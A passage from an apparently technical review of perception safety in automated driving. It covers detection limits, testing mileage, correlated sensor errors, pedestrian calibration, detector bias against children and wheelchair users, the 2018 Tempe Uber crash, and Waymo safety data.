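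Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically examine how much of the safety case would apply to one. The simulated roads contained almost nothing except what the team had put there, so the system had few chances to mistake an ordinary object for a person. All the basic shapes shared one simplified radar signature. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road.

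### Detection before and after release

SMIRK uses its detector only while driving. Hodge and colleagues' review finds uses for detection throughout a system's life:

- When engineers write the specification, they can set measurable targets for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.
- When they collect data, they can use a detector to find gaps in coverage and examples with wrong labels.
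- During training and verification, a detector can reveal regions of the ODD that the network has not learned, and the frequency of such inputs can be one of the criteria for release.
- After release, it can raise alarms about single inputs and also reveal gradual changes, such as new kinds of vehicle on the road.

The release decision needs more than one kind of check, as an example with traffic signs shows. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign that is well represented in the data. A detector that measures distance from the training data could flag the Chinese sign and miss the third one. Hodge and colleagues also consider Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles inadequate as monitors in most safety-critical systems, though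 useful for verification.

Hodge and colleagues warn mainly against treating a metric as a guarantee of safety. They write that some researchers equate "in distribution" with safe and "out of distribution" with unsafe, and then use a detector's accuracy to measure how safely the system will operate. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to cause serious harm. Conversely, a car can handle many unfamiliar situations safely. Hodge and colleagues add that most research measures how unfamiliar data affects the network alone, without tracing how the error affects what the vehicle does. The construction worker in SMIRK illustrates the problem, because the component met every limit the team applied while rejecting real people who needed the car to brake.

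### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each kilometre, independently of the others. The chance of driving $N$ kilometres without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or worse with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

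By the rule of three, a test with no failures must be about three times as long as the average distance between failures that it is meant to demonstrate. Even if SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample of what it might meet, they would support only the claim that it fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of cases.

Gottschalk and colleagues apply the rule to road deaths. Germany had 3,046 in 2019, or one for every 250 million kilometres driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, its developer would need 750 million kilometres without a death. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 15 million hours, or about 21 months for 1,000 cars driving day and night. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 1.2 billion kilometres. A major software update could force the developer to start again, unless it can argue that the earlier results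 still apply.

The target is probably stricter than human performance. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the public will expect automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception errors may account for only a tenth to a half of the permitted risk. They estimate that testing perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images in the best case, at one image per ten metres driven. Labelling these by hand at the German minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of the country's annual economic output. They acknowledge that several of their assumptions are guesses, but even a thousandth of their estimate would be 1.5 billion images.

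Counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the driving distance needed by a factor of about 100, so a large fleet could drive far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers. Labelling images automatically would reduce the cost, but the labelling network might share errors with the one under test. The conformal methods described earlier have the same problem, since a stricter limit on errors requires more calibration images.

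### When two sensors fail together

Redundancy appears to reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one object in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. The developer could then test each system for a failure rate of one in 1,000, which takes thousands of examples instead of millions. In Gottschalk and colleagues' best case, using two independent systems reduces the number of test images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million.

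Multiplying the error rates is valid only if the errors are independent. For two systems with the same error rate $p$, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The table applies the formula to an error rate of one in 1,000.

| Correlation | Objects that both systems miss, per million |
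|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as common. In the best case above, it would raise the number of test images from 52 million to 37 billion.

Sensor errors can be correlated even when the sensors are not connected. Suppose camera and lidar each miss 0.1% of objects in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 5% of objects appear in fog. Each sensor then misses about 0.6% overall, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one joint miss in 28,000 objects. But if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the true rate is about one in 2,000, because fog makes both sensors worse at the same time.

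A monitor that uses the segmentation network's own logits or features is even more closely tied to the errors it is meant to catch. If the network confidently labels the mattress as road, the monitor's score may be low for the same reason. Suppose the network misses one object in 1,000, and the monitor overlooks one object in 20 overall but half of those the network misses. One object in 2,000 then goes undetected, rather than the one in 20,000 obtained by multiplying the two overall rates. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's miss rate on the network's errors. Measuring that rate takes a lot of data, since collecting 100 such errors requires about 100,000 objects.

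Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of separate networks correlate, using handwritten letters and small photographs. When two networks were trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference. Giving each network different training images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs, so the errors were still far from independent.

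They then added a penalty during training for making the same mistakes. On the letters, a very strong penalty reduced the correlation between the networks' errors to below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of the pair's combined prediction by almost one percentage point. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. At least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent.

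Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from the lowest correlations they observed that redundancy could reduce the test data by at most a factor of ten. Their networks were small and had high error rates, and some of the shared mistakes may come from characters that are hard for anyone to read. Camera, lidar and radar differ more from one another than five views of the same digit do, so their errors could be less correlated. The experiments show that a developer cannot assume independent errors, but they do not establish how much redundancy would reduce the test data for a real car.

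If two systems each have an error rate of one in 1,000, the correlation between their errors must be no higher than about 0.001 for the joint error rate to be near one in a million. Showing that the correlation is this low takes millions of examples, about as many as testing the combined system directly.

### Learning from alarms

Developers can also use alarms to find out what is missing from the training data. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers a hypothetical case in which an automated car has hit a dog and investigators want to find earlier encounters with dogs in the recorded drives. The system searches the recordings for unknown objects on the road, tracks each one from frame to frame, and stores cropped images of it. When an investigator types "dog", CLIP retrieves the sequences that best match the word. Storing only scenes with alarms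 also saves bandwidth and space, since a fleet records more video than anyone could upload or watch.

*Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) extends this to training. A developer chooses a new class from the detected objects, the system retrieves similar examples, and a small added network learns the class. The original network stays frozen to preserve its performance on the old classes. Adding 16 classes to a network trained on Cityscapes gave a mean IoU of 77.8% on the new classes, compared with 80.3% on the original 19. Rubbish bins reached 95.3%, but bottles only 55.6% and crutches 54.6%. The figures may be too high, because the training and test images came from the same retrieved examples and could show the same object moments apart.

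Rare objects may provide too few examples to learn from. Each class added separately makes the network about 4% larger, although training several together could reduce this. New tests are needed even if the original network is frozen, because pixels previously assigned to an old class can be reassigned to the new one. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a change to the safety case as well, which may require a revised ODD and new evidence.

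The alarms also provide a biased sample. If the detector gives a grey mattress the same score as asphalt, the scene is never collected, and retraining on the collected scenes may leave the error in place. The 2023 system also discards tracks shorter than ten frames, which removes false alarms but also objects that were detected only briefly. To find what the detector misses, developers need recordings chosen in other ways, such as random samples, near-collisions and scenes where lidar detected an obstacle that the camera system did not.

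## Limits for pedestrian safety

Missing a pedestrian is among the worst errors a segmentation network can make, but it barely affects common measures of calibration and accuracy because pedestrians cover few pixels. The network may also predict clear road with high confidence where the pedestrian is.

### Errors that averages hide

Suppose 1% of the pixels in an image show people, and the network's confidence on those pixels exceeds its accuracy by 0.30. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap between confidence and accuracy by its number of pixels, so these pixels raise it by at most 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling achieved an overall ECE of 1.2% on Cityscapes, but an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether the network is this overconfident about people.

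Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2022), in *On the calibration of underrepresented classes in LiDAR-based semantic segmentation*, evaluated uncertainty estimates separately for each class. They tested three networks on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled lidar scans from suburban streets. For each class, they removed the most uncertain points step by step and recalculated the IoU of the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, misclassified points are removed first and IoU rises quickly. Their score, AUSE, is the area between this IoU curve and the ideal curve, which results from removing all errors first, so lower is better. Pedestrian points that the network assigns to another class with low uncertainty stay in the data until late and worsen the score.

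AUSE was between 0.05 and 0.12 for cars, but between 0.76 and 2.48 for people and between 0.54 and 2.56 for cyclists. The uncertainty estimates were much worse at identifying errors on people and cyclists than on cars. Dreissig and colleagues call this calibration, although AUSE depends only on how the uncertainty estimates rank the points, not on the probabilities themselves.

AUSE can also give a perfect score to a class that a network never labels correctly. Several of the networks never labelled a motorcyclist correctly, so the IoU for that class stayed at zero whichever points were removed. The ideal curve was zero too, and because the two curves matched, the class got a perfect score. Anyone who uses AUSE therefore has to read it alongside IoU.

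In the follow-up *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*, Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023) gave rare classes more weight in training. By their formula, a class that covers 0.1% of the points counts about ten times as much per point as one that covers 20%. IoU for people rose from 0.29 to 0.56, and AUSE fell from 2.90 to 0.88. For cyclists, IoU rose from zero to 0.55, but AUSE also rose, from a meaningless zero to 1.88, which makes a clear improvement look like a setback. The weighting also made uncertainty estimates slightly worse for some common classes, such as buildings.

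Newer results use ECE itself. Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026), in *Invascal*, tested a lidar network on rural Australian roads in the rain. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Method | People | Cars | All classes | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 71 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 71 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 54.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
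| Invascal | 54.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 65 |

Temperature scaling removed almost a quarter of the overall error but less than a tenth of the error on people. Invascal, the paper's own method, did slightly better. It adds an output that estimates how much evidence supports the prediction at each point. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 but the evidence is weak, the method flattens them to 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. With strong evidence they become 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The method never changes the order of the classes, so a person labelled as road keeps that label, but with lower confidence.

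The network segmented people poorly on these roads, with an IoU of 21%. The same design reached 73% on an urban dataset, so the calibration gap may well be smaller there. All of these figures come from lidar, and the gap could differ for cameras.

A network can have a low overall ECE and still fail completely to find people. On the rural roads, one of the older evidential losses that Turacan and colleagues tested reduced the network's ECE from 4.8% to 1.5%, while IoU for people fell from 21% to zero. Mean IoU dropped by only about two points, so someone checking only ECE and mean IoU would not have noticed that the network no longer found people.

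### How a pedestrian disappears

Suppose a network gives every pixel of a distant child a probability of 0.99 for road and 0.001 for person. Entropy is below 0.1, out of a maximum of 2.94. The cost-based rule from the earlier example, which counts a missed person as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, still chooses "road". MetaSeg has no person segment to examine. Every check based on the network's probabilities fails here because the network is confident in the wrong class.

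Distance makes this more likely because it leaves the network less to work with. A person of height $H$ at distance $D$ covers

$$h = \frac{N H}{2 D \tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels from head to foot, where $N$ is the number of rows in the image and $\theta$ is the camera's vertical angle of view. With 1,024 rows and an angle of 30 degrees, the image covers 32 metres from top to bottom at a distance of 60 metres. An adult 1.7 metres tall is then 54 pixels high, and a child of 1.1 metres is 35. If the network works at an eighth of full resolution, the adult shrinks to about seven cells by two, and most of those cells also contain some background. At 100 km/h, 60 metres is already less than the car needs to stop.

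A narrower lens makes a pedestrian larger in the image but captures less of the pavement on either side. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) describes a camera setup in which 1,080 pixel rows cover a height of only 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres. With that setup, the same adult at 60 metres would be about 150 pixels high.

Occlusion also removes pixels, and its effect depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari et al., 2025) tested eight object detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was 32 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden than for those whose left ankle was visible. For the left eye, the difference was only 4 points. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector,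 missed 8% of people overall, and a hidden ankle added 9 points. The hidden ankle itself is probably not the cause, since people whose ankles are hidden are often standing behind a parked car, which also hides the rest of their legs.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold, which gives a rough idea of how many missed people still appear in a detector's output with low confidence. The table shows the percentage of people missed.

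| Detector | Threshold of 0.5 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| CSP | 35.8 | 12.6 |
| ALFNet | 43.9 | 7.2 |
| MGAN | 44.4 | 15.1 |

ALFNet had drawn a box around most of the people it missed at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but those boxes scored below the threshold. A lower threshold or a better decision rule could recover these people, but with more false alarms. For the remaining 7%, ALFNet had no matching box at any confidence. The split could differ in segmentation, because some of the low-confidence boxes may match by chance and because segmentation labels pixels instead of drawing boxes. The data also exclude people less than 60 pixels tall, such as the adult in the wide-angle example.

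At night, dark clothing can look much like asphalt, and camera images have less contrast and more noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images and found that they missed an average of 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. The study covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded, so these cases were easier than many on a real street.

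Research on segmentation tends to study false detections of people more than missed ones. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) looks for recurring false detections of people and bicycles, such as a traffic pole labelled as a person, so a pattern of missed people would not show up in its results.

### Weighting errors by danger

If the network labels a child 35 pixels high and 10 wide as road, about 350 pixels are wrong. That is 0.017% of a Cityscapes image, less than the network might lose along the edge of one building. Cheng and colleagues propose a test that looks for dangerous clusters of errors instead of counting all wrong pixels. It compares the label map with human labels:

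1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, such as the part of the image that contains the car's planned path.
2. Ignore errors on the edge of an object if the wrong label belongs to whatever is on the other side of the edge. This assumes that the planner keeps a sufficient distance from objects.
3. Slide a square window across the image. If the share of wrong pixels in any window exceeds a limit, the image counts as unsafe.

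The smallest window should match the smallest object that matters at a given distance. For the missed child, a 10 × 10 window would still contain about 80 wrong pixels after step 2 removed the outline. The image would therefore fail under any reasonable limit, but it would pass if the same 350 errors were scattered along a roofline.

The test has to use more than one window size, because an image can pass with a small window and fail with a larger one. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, no 2 × 2 window has more than one wrong pixel in four, but a 3 × 3 window has four in nine. With a limit of 40%, the image passes at the first size and fails at the second. The test has to try larger windows up to the size that would stay within the limit even if one window contained every wrong pixel in the image. With 10,000 wrong pixels and a limit of one half, that size is 142 × 142.

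The test can also miss dangerous errors. A pedestrian only two pixels wide consists entirely of edge, so step 2 can erase them. Someone on the pavement may be outside the critical region and step into it a second later. The basic version gives the same weight to labelling a car as a truck and labelling a person as road, although Cheng and colleagues suggest adding weights for different confusions. Because the test needs human labels, it can help engineers choose a network but cannot raise an alarm during driving.

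### An unusual member of a known class

A detector of unknown objects may not find a person the segmentation network has overlooked, because "person" is one of the 19 classes and a good anomaly score should be low for its members. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a network may or may not classify rare members of a known class correctly. The anomaly scores for these rare members could likewise be high or low.

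Children are shaped and dressed roughly like smaller adults, so their features probably lie close to those of other people. A low anomaly score is then correct, but it does not reveal the error if the network has labelled a child as road. Anomaly scores for wheelchair users are harder to predict. The upper body fits the "person" class well, but the wheelchair's frame and wheels fit no class neatly. The detector may flag the chair but not its occupant, and the planner could then receive one road user as two objects.

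A pedestrian in a carnival costume that hides the face and limbs is quite likely to receive a high score. This helps if the network had labelled the pedestrian as road or vegetation. It can do harm if the network had correctly chosen "person" and the system replaces that label with "unknown", because the planner then loses the information that the object can walk. Passing both the label and the score to the planner would be safer.

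An obstacle detector is meant to detect anything on the road surface that is not road, so a person lying on the road is perhaps the strongest case for using one. But a body 30 centimetres high and 60 metres away covers only about 10 rows of pixels in the image from the wide-angle camera described above. Benchmarks for unknown objects provide little information about any of these cases because they treat people as a known class.

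*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that driving datasets such as Cityscapes, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish pedestrians who use a wheelchair, walker or cane from other pedestrians. Without those labels, these datasets can't be used to calculate how often a network misses people who use mobility aids.

PMMA provides more than 28,000 outdoor images with such labels. Liu and colleagues trained seven object detectors on it, and six did far worse on people who covered less than 32 × 32 pixels than on those who covered at least 96 × 96. The dataset is a start, but its images differ from what a car's camera would record. Graduate students acted out the roles in a car park, and the camera was on a pole four metres high. The training and test images also come from the same day and place.

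*WheelPose* (2024) gives examples of wheelchair users whom a standard model for estimating body posture missed completely. It detected them after further training on computer-generated images of wheelchair users. Before that training, the model already did well on people who faced the camera, so the failures depended partly on viewing angle. A 2025 review, *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, still describes detecting people with mobility aids as underexplored. For people who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids, more labelled examples may help more than a better anomaly score.

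### Which pedestrians go undetected

The newest work on bias concerns driving decisions more than detection. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models and vision-language models reproduce the racial and gender biases that human drivers show when deciding whether to yield. A car with these biases could detect a pedestrian correctly and still fail to yield, and pixel-level uncertainty estimates would not correct that failure.

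Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with straight elbows and people whose legs were close together, which usually means that they were standing still. The side view matters most because drivers see people crossing the road from the side. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between postures, which could partly reflect its broader training data.

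The study by Li and colleagues covers age, gender and skin tone. They added labels to 8,311 images from four street-scene datasets. They counted a pedestrian as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. The table gives the percentage of adults and children missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 |
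| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8 | 43.9 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The relative gap was largest for the better detectors. PRNet missed children about 1.4 times as often as adults, and Cascade R-CNN about five times. At night, the average miss rate for children rose to 63%. This figure is less certain because the night images showed only 71 children, judging by the published percentages.

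Li and colleagues suggest that detectors have trouble with children because of their size, since children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so we cannot tell from their data whether detectors also have trouble with children for other reasons. The distinction matters to engineers because higher resolution would help with small boxes, while a lack of children in the training data would call for more images of children.

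Gender made almost no difference by day. At night, the detectors missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

The result for skin tone has changed. A King's College London press release on the same research reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for darker-skinned ones. In the 2024 version of the paper, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a small difference in the opposite direction. Three general-purpose detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that found precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The 2024 figures are based on 789 dark-skinned pedestrians from a single American dataset, about 119 of them at night. The evidence for a gap by age is therefore much stronger than for one by skin tone.

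All these studies test research models on single images. A production car has other sensors and captures each pedestrian in many frames, which could narrow the gaps, but less so if the same small, dark or half-hidden people are hard for every sensor to detect.

### The Tempe crash

An automated car must predict what a person will do as well as detect them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. According to the NTSB, the road was dry and had street lighting, and the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel.

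The timeline below combines NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News with accounts from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article on the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It changed its label for her several times and restarted its tracking each time. |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer round what it took for a stationary object. |
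| 1.2 | It recognized that a collision was imminent. The car was moving at 40 mph (64 km/h) and began to slow gradually. |
| 0.2 | It alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel. |

Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the changing labels, but according to the NTSB, the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path".

The system discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her label, and then treated her as a new object. This loss was critical. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about six metres in the 4.4 seconds between detection and the recognition of an emergency. A tracker that kept all her positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever her label.

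The car initially had plenty of time to stop. At 64 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and with a half-second reaction time and hard braking at 7 m/s² it can stop within about 32 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 21 metres away, and even with full braking from then it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. It did not brake hard because Uber's developers had disabled the automated emergency manoeuvres, which were known to behave erratically. According to KPBS (2019), the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

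Better handling of uncertainty could have changed what happened in the first four seconds. A system that maintained one track and spread its probability over several classes would have kept the record of her movement when the most likely class changed. A planner could also have treated the frequent reclassifications as a warning and slowed the car until the label stopped changing, even if the object had a low probability of being a person.

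Better uncertainty estimates could not have addressed other causes. An unknown-object detector would have added little, since the sensors had already detected the pedestrian. The system was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. If the possible explanations do not include a pedestrian crossing there, even perfectly calibrated probabilities can cover only the others. The closed-set problem therefore also affects movement prediction. Finally, a correct alarm could not have triggered emergency braking, which the developers had switched off.

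An uncertainty estimate also would not have made the operator look at the road. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was assessing its own software, after extensive changes and with full knowledge of the crash. Its claim suggests that the crash was avoidable with the car's sensors, but cannot show how much any single change contributed.

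The disabled brakes also show how false alarms can indirectly lead to deaths. Developers may turn off a safety function that acts erratically, leaving it unavailable when it is needed.

### What robotaxi records can show

By June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver. The strongest published evidence on their safety comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with benchmarks for human drivers derived from police-reported crashes. Human Progress reports that the study found a reduction of 92% in crashes involving pedestrians and 82% in those involving cyclists and motorcyclists.

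The figure has held up as the fleet has grown. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over more than 220 million miles in five cities, up to March 2026. These results make it hard to argue that perception errors prevent automated cars from protecting pedestrians in general. However, they apply to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo supplied the driving data.

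A single percentage for all pedestrians can hide poor results for a small group, just as an average over pixels can. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the same distance, five of them wheelchair users, and the automated fleet injured seven, including five wheelchair users. Injuries would fall by 93% overall, but wheelchair users would be no safer. Ruling this out would require breaking down the injury record by group, and the numbers for rare groups would be very small. The same applies to a comparison of day and night.

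Fleet results measure the safety of the whole system, not the contribution of an uncertainty layer. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, cautious planning and a separate check on each planned path, and any of these could account for much of the reduction. Crash counts are also too low to isolate a modest effect. If a fleet had 10 pedestrian injury crashes with an uncertainty layer and would have had 12 without it, the layer would have prevented one crash in six. But a count of about 10 typically varies by about three through chance alone, so a comparison of two such fleets could easily miss the difference or even show more crashes in the fleet with the layer.
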